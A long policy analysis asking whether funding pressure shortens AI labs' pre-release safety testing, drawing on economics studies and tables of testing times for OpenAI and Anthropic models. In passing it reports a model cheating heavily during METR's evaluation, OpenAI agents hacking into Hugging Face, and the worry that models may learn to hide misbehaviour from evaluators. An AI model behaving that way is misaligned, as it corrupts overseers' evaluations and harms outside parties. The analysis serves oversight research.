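In their later paper, Carpenter and colleagues extended the data to 2007 and found that drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. They suspected that reviewers had run out of time for the last stage of review, deciding what the label should warn about and how to manage the drug's risks.

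Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded to that paper in a comment, *Time Enough for Safety*. They found clear errors in the data and thought the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. After they fixed both problems, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also challenged the 2008 study, so both sides were already involved in the dispute.

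A separate analysis, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), supports Carpenter, though with a smaller effect. It covered 222 new treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The study seems to have counted milder problems too, since about a third of the treatments had at least one safety event.

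It also found that treatments with reviews shorter than 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events, so a quick review was not dangerous in itself. Reviewers probably finish the easy cases quickly, leaving the difficult ones until near the deadline. Difficult drugs might have more safety problems later however long the FDA spent on them, which is the main reason to doubt all the near-deadline results.

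### The December rush

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoided this problem by studying when regulators approved drugs. Their data included 3,312 American drug applications and 4,871 approvals in Europe and Asia. Regulators made 18.64 per cent of their approvals in December, more than double the average for other months, although none had a formal December target and the FDA's reporting year ends in September. The economists concluded that officials like to finish pending work before the calendar year ends.

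Drugs approved in December had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of any month showed a similar increase. The December drugs had even more reported adverse effects in years when an unusually large share of approvals fell in that month. December drugs were no more novel than other drugs, and adjusting for how widely American patients used them did not change the result.

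Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing weak applications to reach regulators in December. They calculated when each decision was due under the FDA's timetable and found no extra adverse effects among drugs due in December. That makes strategic timing unlikely, but it also raises doubts about their own explanation that December reviews are careless. If they are, drugs due in December should do worse too, unless the FDA decided most of them in another month.

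If the December effect is real, a fixed date can reduce safety even when no money depends on it. So if researchers found that a lab shortened testing ahead of a funding deadline, they would need to compare this with testing ahead of other fixed launch dates before concluding that funding was the cause.

Rushing could do more damage at an AI lab than at the FDA. By the time a drug reaches the agency, its maker has typically spent five to ten years testing it on people, so a hurried reviewer may misread the evidence but still has it. Much of the evidence about a new AI model comes from the few weeks of testing before release, so if a lab cuts that testing short, some of the evidence is never collected. A lab also earns money from the models it approves, whereas the FDA earns nothing from drug sales.

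The drug studies were possible because doctors, patients and manufacturers report adverse effects, and regulators can change a label years later. A lab can also add safeguards to a model after release, but if the model helped someone plan an attack, the lab might never find out.

### Companies short of cash

Having less to spend can also make a company less safe. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from individual American workplaces with their parent companies' accounts from 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries the following year were 5.6 per cent higher relative to the average, and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5 per cent higher.

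Debt and injuries might rise together for other reasons, for example because bad managers cause both. Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes differences between companies that stay constant. Injuries were related to earlier debt but not to future debt, so injuries are less likely to have caused the borrowing. But when they made the same within-workplace comparison for cash holdings and cash flow, the link with injuries disappeared.

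They therefore studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis in 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Each event affected some companies and not others, and a company exposed to one was no more likely to be exposed to the rest. Across these tests, an increase of one standard deviation in cash flow reduced injuries by 8.4 to 11.9 per cent. Unmeasured differences between the affected companies and the others could still explain the results, but the same kind of difference would have to be present in all three cases.

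Safety is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw found that company value fell by 6.1 per cent for each standard deviation rise in the injury rate, which suggests that skimping on safety costs shareholders money too. A company short of cash may still cut safety spending, just as it may turn down other profitable investments. Cohn and Wardlaw also noted that companies don't generally track how much they spend on workplace safety. This makes quiet cuts easier, as it does at AI labs.

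An earlier study by Filer and Golbe, which Cohn and Wardlaw discuss, seems to contradict their findings. It found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. But its sample was small, and it did not compare each company with itself over time. It also counted violations that inspectors found, whereas Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries. A company can cut safety spending in ways that inspectors miss. Similarly, a lab under financial pressure could keep publishing a full set of test results while its staff put less effort into finding out what the model can do.

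Product recalls are a closer parallel to a faulty AI model than workplace injuries are, because customers bear much of the harm. Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017), in *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, found that companies with more debt, or a higher chance of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe. They used two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries to check that the financial trouble came first. Recalls are an imperfect measure of danger, though, because a company short of cash might put off an expensive recall. If so, recalls understate the effect of debt on product safety.

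Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are conditions such as a limit on total debt. When a company breaks one, its lenders gain more say over how it spends money and can add to the financial pressure on it. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that safety got worse for ordinary employees after companies broke covenants, and attributed this to the cost-cutting that creditors impose. Companies that break covenants are often in financial trouble already, so it is hard to separate the effect of the lenders from the effect of the trouble. The finding probably matters more to the data-centre companies that borrow on the labs' behalf than to the labs.

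These effects are modest, but they are for a setback of one standard deviation, which is ordinary. A lab that lost access to funding while it owed tens of billions of dollars for computing would face a much larger setback, and nobody knows whether the effect on safety would grow in proportion. An employer also pays for some of the harm from injuries to its workers, through lost working time, lawsuits and the higher wages people demand for dangerous jobs, while a lab would pay for a much smaller share of the harm from a catastrophe that hurt people outside the company.

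### When business is too good

In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) found that injury rates and safety violations at American metal mines rose substantially when world metal prices, which no single mine controls, went up. Higher prices make each hour of production more valuable, so stopping work to fix a hazard costs more. But when a shock gave mines extra cash without making production more profitable, injuries fell.

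The mines thus faced two pressures that can work in opposite directions, and an AI lab would too. In a boom, each week of testing costs a lab more in lost sales, but the lab can easily afford its testers. In the mines, the pressure from lost sales was stronger. If AI followed the same pattern, booming demand might harm safety more than a shortage of cash would, and a downturn that reduced both sales and investment could even lead labs to test for longer.

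But customers and investors don't always leave together. If a lab's sales kept growing while investors lost interest, delaying a release would be as expensive as ever, and the lab would have less money for safety. OpenAI's position in late 2026 is close to this.

### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines have good data on both profits and accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each year's accidents with the previous year's operating profit margin. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

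The basic estimate was only marginally significant. It became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average, so the result was not simply due to some airlines having better managers. Rose also used the previous year's profits, so the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. However, an airline's management could still change from one year to the next and affect both profits and accidents.

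The smallest airlines in the sample seem to account for much of the effect. For them, each additional percentage point of profit margin was associated with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear relationship. The accident figures were too imprecise to establish that small and large airlines differed, but Rose found a much sharper difference in reports of less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986. These reports are less reliable because airlines have some choice about what to report. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more incident reports, which could mean that profitable airlines were more honest.

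Rose suggested that big airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may watch them more closely. The funding explanation would be reassuring about a lab like Google DeepMind, whose parent can usually borrow. The oversight explanation would be less reassuring, because no inspector has comparable authority over how a frontier lab tests its models.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University (BYU) found a different pattern in later data on 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, a period with 915 accidents. As BYU described the results, airlines were most likely to have an accident when their financial performance was very close to target. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 per cent for every 10 per cent that an airline finished above or below its target. According to *Study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident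 rates* (2011), the pattern also held for 5,829 less serious incidents.

Madsen's results agree with Rose's that more profit goes with fewer accidents among airlines that beat their targets. The results conflict for airlines that miss their targets by a lot, which Rose would expect to be the most dangerous. Madsen doubted that managers deliberately cut safety to reach a target, but thought people take more risks when a goal is within reach. He based each airline's target on its own recent performance, so managers may not always have had that target in mind.

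This pattern is worrying for labs whose funding depends on milestones, as some of Anthropic's does. A lab 2 per cent short of a revenue target might be more tempted to release early than one 40 per cent short with no hope of reaching it. So the lab in the worst financial shape may not be the most likely to cut corners.

### Going public and raising money in a boom

Airlines and factories are older businesses than AI labs, and most were not trying to invent something. Start-ups and newly listed companies are more like AI labs, but the research on them measures innovation instead of safety.

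Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, studied American companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, and compared those that completed the listing with those that withdrew and stayed private. Strong companies are more likely to complete a listing, so a direct comparison would be misleading. Bernstein therefore used changes in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing, because a fall in the index made companies more likely to withdraw for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their research.

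Going public made companies' own inventions less important, as measured by citations from later patents, which fell by roughly 40 per cent per patent. Skilled inventors left, and those who stayed did less influential work, although the companies also hired new inventors and bought technology from outside. The main weakness of this result is that a falling stock market could affect research in ways other than stopping companies from going public.

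If safety researchers behave like inventors, a newly listed lab could lose some of its best evaluators without cutting its safety budget. This is speculative, and patents don't measure testing. Bernstein's results also cover only what happens after a listing, so they don't show whether a lab rushes a model out beforehand. His method does confirm that a funding window can close in the two months after a company files.

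*Investment Cycles and Startup Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) compared American start-ups that received their first venture funding in hot and cold markets between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in hot markets were more likely to go bankrupt, but the ones that went public had higher valuations, more patents and more citations than similar companies funded in cold markets. Plentiful money seems to lead investors to back riskier and more original ideas. Hot markets may also attract more original founders, although Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found signs that the money itself played a part.

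A downturn might therefore affect which new AI companies get started more than how existing ones behave. That could leave fewer labs competing, but it would not give the remaining labs a direct reason to test for longer.

### Hardship that has arrived and hardship that firms expect

Most of these studies look at firms that were already short of money. Rose used the previous year's profits, Cohn and Wardlaw used existing debt and changes in cash flow, and the research on loan covenants looked at companies that had already broken one. These studies are good evidence for the budget effect, but much weaker evidence that a company with cash reserves would cut safety because it expected investors to leave.

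Kini and colleagues came closest to studying an expected funding shortage. They found that companies with more debt falling due at the start of the financial crisis had more trouble with recalls. These companies knew they would soon have to repay or replace their loans, just as lenders were pulling back. A lab that needs to close a funding round within months is in a similar position. But the crisis had already begun, so the companies were facing actual hardship as well as the prospect of more.

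The FDA's reviewers knew what was coming and exactly when. The drug studies therefore apply best to a lab that has a fixed date for a stock market listing or will lose a tranche of funding if it misses a deadline. They probably overstate the effect of a vaguer fear that funding will fall.

Data on accidents and other outcomes will not do much to show whether financial pressure affects safety at AI labs. Rose had nearly a thousand airline accidents to study and still got only a marginally significant result in her basic analysis. There are few frontier labs, and the disasters that most worry evaluators have not happened. Even if a funding shortage doubled the chance of a catastrophe, several years without one would be weak evidence that labs were being careful. Researchers therefore have to look at how long labs test their models and how much they spend on safety.

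## Testing times from 2022 to mid-2026 compared with funding conditions

People who argue that AI labs have become hastier usually compare two OpenAI models. The company spent about six months preparing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, while some testers had only days with o3, which it released in April 2025. If fear of losing funding caused the change, testing should have got shorter when money was scarce or expected to become scarce. The cases with known dates allow a rough check of this, although the figures measure several different things.

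### Six months for GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company then spent six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration". Fortune (2023) described the six months as fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use, so some of this was ordinary product work. OpenAI had begun some safety tests earlier, on unfinished versions, so the testing period is longer if counted from the first test.

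Outside testers never had access to the finished model. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and acquire resources. The center could not fine-tune those versions, and the one OpenAI released was better at solving problems and could take in more text at once. Critics later complained of similar shortcomings in o3's testing.

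OpenAI's reasons for working on GPT-4 for six months before launch included an unusual one, a worry that launching it would start a race in which safety standards fell. OpenAI also recruited forecasters, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this danger, but it launched without the further delay.

Funding was tight across the technology industry for much of this time. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI only in January 2023, about five months after testing began. The longest testing period on record therefore started when funding was at its tightest in these years. This doesn't show that scarce funding made OpenAI careful, because Microsoft was already a backer and OpenAI may have been confident of getting more money. There was also little competition in chatbots until ChatGPT took off in December 2022.

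### One week for GPT-4o

GPT-4o gave OpenAI its first big chance to use the formal procedure it had in place by spring 2024 for testing whether its models could cause a catastrophe. A Washington Post investigation, republished by the Sun Journal, found that testers squeezed this work into one week to meet a May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. One of the Post's three anonymous sources said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

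A member of OpenAI's testing team agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough. The team had held rehearsals and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready when the model arrived, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with executives that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. This fallback was arguably worth more than a few extra days of testing. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

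OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives a much longer period for a different kind of testing. More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, had access to successive versions from early March to late June, which covered about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May and six weeks after it. The week in the Post's report covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. Correct figures for GPT-4o's testing time can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, depending on which tests they include.

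OpenAI wasn't obviously short of money in spring 2024, and that October it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion. Rivalry with Google more simply explains the launch date, because OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post's report on GPT-4o's safety testing doesn't mention investors. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI in February, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates, which suggests GPT-4o was not an isolated case.

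### Days for o3

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that testers had less time and fewer resources, according to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

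The testing had also become less thorough. OpenAI had promised to check whether someone could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons. Doing this properly means fine-tuning the model on specialised data, but OpenAI had done so only with older, less capable models, according to The Decoder's summary of the report. Former employees also objected to tests on checkpoints, which are versions saved before a model is finished. One told the newspaper that it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator.

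OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". The point about automation is fair. If automated tests let a team do twelve times as much in a day, two weeks of testing in 2025 would cover almost as much as six months did in 2023.

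But automation mostly speeds up tests that somebody has already designed, and people still have to notice dangers that nobody thought to test for. Windows Central relayed a Financial Times report in which a person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, so two weeks of automated tests might have missed them.

OpenAI released o3 five days after the newspaper's report. In the model's system card, OpenAI said METR worked on earlier checkpoints for 15 days, while METR described the same work as taking three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Either way, METR had longer than the "days" in the headlines, but it wanted more time. METR said in TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* that it had tried only simple scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and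 work in steps) and that more effort would probably have brought out better performance.

OpenAI was unusually well funded at the time. About two weeks before the release, SoftBank had agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company at a valuation of $300 billion. Nobody quoted in these accounts blamed a shortage of money.

### The same testers over time

Comparing the access time one lab gave one tester across several releases is fairer than comparing the six months of testing for GPT-4 with the days for o3. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists access times from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. The list omits the many models with no published duration, and a tester who gets access seven days before launch may not have seven days to test.

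METR had six days with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It then had about three weeks with o3. In August 2025 it had three weeks with GPT-5, starting four weeks before release. In November it spent two weeks on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it considered a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5. So METR's time with OpenAI's models got longer for most of the year in which newspapers reported that testing had collapsed. Other testers may have had less time. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

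Anthropic's outside testers have had little time, despite the company's reputation for caution. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one week. The UK's AI Security Institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, tested Opus 4.5 for eight days, and had three working days with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received its first version of Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long. Anthropic acknowledged that the testers of Sonnet 4.5 had worked at "fairly short notice".

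The only figure miclchen found for Google DeepMind is vague. Outside groups had "a number of weeks" with a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Among the recent models on the list, only GPT-5's testing time came close. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems. They don't have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that fail.

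### The testers' complaints of July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers complained in late July 2026 of having far less time than before to study models ahead of release, in some cases "days instead of weeks". The complaints came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked into Hugging Face. Axios did not name the labs responsible, give dates for the shortened testing or include a lab's reply on this point, so the complaints can't be matched to any one company's finances.

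A week of access may also allow much less than a week of useful work. Testers often shared a single connection to the model with other groups and quickly hit its usage limits. Some tests had also become very expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder cybersecurity test that would require buying details of unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Evaluators' lack of money can therefore weaken testing even when the labs are rich.

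*Optimal stopping*, published by the UK's AISI in August 2026, describes a similar pressure on testing time. Thorough evaluations were taking longer and costing more, while rapid releases left less time to run them. Some needed hundreds of millions of tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, and the institute had earlier found that tests on a fixed budget can underestimate newer models. This partly undermines OpenAI's argument about automation, because although computers can do more testing in a day than they used to, a model that can work on a task for hours takes much longer to test.

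Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows resulted from a deeper problem. Labs provide access voluntarily, he said, so testers "have to stay on their good side". This may also make testers complain less. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found that many questions remained about the field's independence and the state of its science.

### The cases side by side

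| Model and release | Testing time | What the figure covers | Reported by | Funding at the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | About six months | OpenAI's safety work and refinement | OpenAI | Technology downturn, then Microsoft's investment in January |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | "A number of weeks" | Outside testing | miclchen | Alphabet's profits |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks | Sun Journal | Plentiful |
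| o1-preview, September 2024 | Six days | METR's access | miclchen | OpenAI three weeks from announcing $6.6 billion |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week | Most of METR's work | miclchen | Anthropic a week from announcing $3.5 billion |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Seven days | METR's access | miclchen | OpenAI a month from announcing up to $40 billion |
| o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | Staff and outside testing | City AM | Two weeks after that deal |
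| o3, April 2025 | 15 days | METR's work | OpenAI | The same |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Three weeks | METR's work | miclchen | $20 billion of that deal still depended on a restructuring |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Seven days at most | UK institute's access | miclchen | Four weeks after Anthropic announced $13 billion |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Two weeks | METR's work | miclchen | Restructuring complete, SoftBank's last payment due in December |
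| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Eight days | UK institute's testing | miclchen | Days after Microsoft and Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $15 billion |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Three working days | UK institute's testing | miclchen | Anthropic a week from announcing $30 billion |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Eight days | SecureBio's biology tests | miclchen | Just after OpenAI's $122 billion round |
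| Unnamed models, July 2026 | "Days instead of weeks" | Outside testing | Axios | Plentiful for Anthropic, less certain for OpenAI |

Most of the short testing times came while investors were competing to fund the labs. The largest reported drop, from six months for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o, coincided with a recovery in AI funding, and the April 2025 complaints followed one of the largest private investments ever made in a company. If scarce money were the main cause of short testing, most of the short testing times should have come when funding was scarce.

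The boom may even have contributed to the haste by creating rivals. OpenAI had little competition in 2022, but by 2025 it was trying to keep up with companies such as Elon Musk's xAI, which was founded in 2023 and raised billions from investors. Booms also made American metal mines less safe.

Mid-2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI was still collecting instalments of its $122 billion, but it had missed revenue targets and analysts doubted that it could list its shares that year. Anthropic was preparing its own listing from a strong position. The shortest testing access in July would be consistent with financial pressure if it came from OpenAI, but not if it came from Anthropic or Google.

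### Fear of a closing window during a boom

People who blame funding can reply that labs most fear losing access to money when a lot of it is on offer. In the worked example of a lab choosing its testing time, a 5 per cent monthly chance of losing a $10 billion round costs an expected $500 million a month, while a 1 per cent monthly chance of losing a $122 billion round costs more than twice as much. But an accident would also cost a more valuable lab more, which is a reason to test for longer.

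This reply would be stronger if testing times fell before a lab secured funding and rose afterwards. Some cases fit that pattern. METR had about a week to test each of o1-preview, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, and each model came out within the five weeks before its developer announced a large investment. METR had longer with o3 and GPT-5, after OpenAI had agreed terms with SoftBank. The UK institute's three days of testing Opus 4.6 ended shortly before Anthropic announced its $30 billion round.

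Other cases don't fit. Anthropic had just secured large sums each time when it gave the UK institute about a week each with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and OpenAI had just closed its biggest round when it gave SecureBio eight days with GPT-5.5. GPT-5 fits least well. OpenAI faced a deadline that summer with $20 billion at stake, yet it gave METR the longest access on the list. But it had to restructure the company to get that money, so launching GPT-5 sooner would not have helped much.

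The apparent matches are also weak evidence. Labs were raising money so often that many releases would have fallen near a funding announcement by chance. Companies also usually settle the terms of a round some time before they announce it, so a model released a week before the announcement probably had little effect on the price.

The larger problem is that private fears about funding can explain any result. A lab's one-week test could be blamed on a shortage of money in a bad year, or on fear of a coming downturn in a good one. We can take this explanation seriously only if separate evidence shows that the lab's leaders were worried about money at the time. There is a little such evidence from December 2025.

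### OpenAI's "code red"

Altman's "code red" of 1 December 2025 was a response to a rival, but it also had a financial side. Before OpenAI released its next model, Altman had privately warned employees that Google's Gemini 3 "could create economic headwinds for OpenAI", according to Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a commentary that drew on reports in The Wall Street Journal and The Information.

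Sam Altman's orders don't suggest that OpenAI was short of cash. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including advertising. Advertising was an obvious way to earn more from ChatGPT's users. Postponing it makes sense if OpenAI was more worried about losing those users, which would hurt its revenue later and its value to investors immediately.

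No large payment seems to have depended on GPT-5.2's launch, since OpenAI had already met the condition for SoftBank's final payment. But the two companies agreed on a new valuation in February, two months after the launch. OpenAI would have had a weaker position in those talks if ChatGPT had been visibly losing to Gemini, so investors could have influenced the launch even though they had set no deadline.

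It is unclear how much the code red changed the release date. According to Tech Trenches, GPT-5.2 launched on 11 December, two to three weeks ahead of schedule. But Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*, found some support for OpenAI's denial that the code red explained the timing. Early customers, including the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking company Notion, had been trying the model for several weeks, so OpenAI had a working version before the memo. Both accounts could be true, since a lab can bring forward the launch of a model that is nearly ready.

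*OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a delay to improve the model, but it does not mention safety tests. OpenAI's Fidji Simo told reporters that the company released models only when it was confident that staff had followed its safety procedures. The length of testing for GPT-5.2 does not seem to be public. The episode is good evidence that competitive and financial worries can together hurry a launch, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI tested less as a result.

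OpenAI might have done the same with unlimited money. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company declared a code red whenever it wanted staff to focus on one goal. Google, which had no venture investors, had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Fortune, 2025).

### What testing times leave out

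Public data on testing times cover only a small and unrepresentative share of models. The list that accompanies METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* includes only 11 evaluation reports from March 2023 to June 2026 that involved a partnership with a developer, and none of these appeared between November 2025 and June 2026. METR spent part of that gap on a broader review of developers' risks. Labs also choose whom to invite. If a lab gives outsiders no access to a model, comparisons like this one usually omit it, although it should count as zero days.

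Researchers can also measure testing time from different starting points. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal for compulsory waiting periods, lists the first checkpoint, the final one, and any checkpoint similar enough to the model the lab eventually deploys. The choice greatly affects the measured testing time for a lab that starts testing during training.

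More testing time doesn't help much if the tests stop working. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol, including its unedited reasoning and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

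METR saw the model cheat but was reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported the behaviour. It said it could become more worried if future models appeared to behave much better, because they might have learned to hide bad behaviour. Ruling that out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing does not provide, however long it lasts.

Release dates are also becoming a poorer guide to when a model starts to pose risks. OpenAI held back parts of GPT-4o at launch, so the model's single release date covers several releases. A lab's own staff can also get a large head start on the public. Using METR's data on Anthropic, Brinton calculated in *If it's not safe for the public* that the company's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capabilities index from late February to late September 2026. Marius Hobbhahn,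 who runs Apollo Research, argued in July that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm".

None of these documents records what a lab's leaders expected investors to do next. In February 2026, Anthropic might have been confident that it could raise more money whenever it liked, or it might have thought the $30 billion was its last chance before a funding downturn. The UK institute's three days with Opus 4.6 are compatible with either expectation.

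## What OpenAI and Anthropic did as funding tightened in late 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI had a clear warning that money might become harder to raise. Bankers advising it on its stock market listing thought volatile technology shares could weaken demand, according to StartupCafe's *OpenAI (ChatGPT) ar amâna listarea la bursă pe anul 2027* (2026), a Romanian article relaying a New York Times report. For most earlier releases, outsiders can only guess what a lab's leaders expected investors to do, but OpenAI's leaders had a specific reason to expect trouble from June onwards, and much of it had arrived by December.

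Anthropic faced the same markets as OpenAI and raised more money in its public offering than any company ever had. If fear of losing funding leads labs to rush releases or shorten testing, the effect should have been stronger at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

| Date in 2026 | Funding | Models and safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late June | Newspapers report that OpenAI may postpone its listing to 2027 | |
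| 3 September | | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra |
| 11 September | Altman rules out a listing in 2026 | |
| 9 October | | Anthropic reports suspending live internet access in its internal evaluations; OpenAI announces that it has dismissed three safety researchers |
| 15 October | | Anthropic announces employee-like access for METR |
| By 24 October | OpenAI has reportedly cut its target valuation | |
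| 26 October | Anthropic publishes its S-1 | OpenAI publishes safety results for GPT-6.1 Terra and gives SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 October | OpenAI's deadline for investors to commit | SecureBio delivers its interim findings |
| 17 November | | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| 18 November | Anthropic sets its share price | |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares start trading as US indexes hit seven-month lows | |
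| Early December | OpenAI's round is still open, and its growth has reportedly stalled | |

### OpenAI's postponed listing and unfilled round

Three days after the bankers' warning became public, Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, reported that Altman was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation. In September Altman gave a different reason for waiting. He told Fortune that with so much public concern about safety, this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and added that "we don't feel pressure on that". Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, thought the safety fears were valid but wondered whether it was easier to discuss an apocalyptic future than present concerns.

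OpenAI responded to the prospect of a weak market by putting off its biggest sale of shares. Safety can't fully explain the delay, because the company was already considering it more than two months before the September alarm. The alarm may have settled a decision that OpenAI had partly made.

In September, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, EconoTimes reported. By 24 October it had cut its target valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026). Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led the round, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026), in which sources described the deal as an "opportunistic" bridge to a listing.

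On Thursday of the following week, Alphabet's shares fell about 12 per cent, their worst day on record, after the company reported that its cash flow had become more negative. OpenAI had given investors until Friday 30 October to commit, and some reduced their planned investments. HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) put the total secured at about $11 billion. OpenAI cut its target from $30 billion to $20 billion and planned to approach wealthy families and individuals for some of the rest.

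*AI boom hits a wall on Wall Street* (Ma, 2026) described both the smaller round and the lower valuation as following that week's sell-off. But Dina had reported the lower valuation before the week's trading began, so investors had doubts about OpenAI in particular. Earlier in October, fears about the debts of smaller computing firms had also pushed down those firms' shares and bonds, which probably made it harder for OpenAI to raise money.

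Investors were becoming choosier about AI, but other companies were still raising large sums. In the last week of October, SpaceX completed $40 billion in borrowing, Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds and Meta announced plans to sell $95 billion of shares. These add up to $160 billion, eight times what OpenAI was now asking for. However, the ratings agency S&P warned that Meta's heavy spending could hurt its credit rating.

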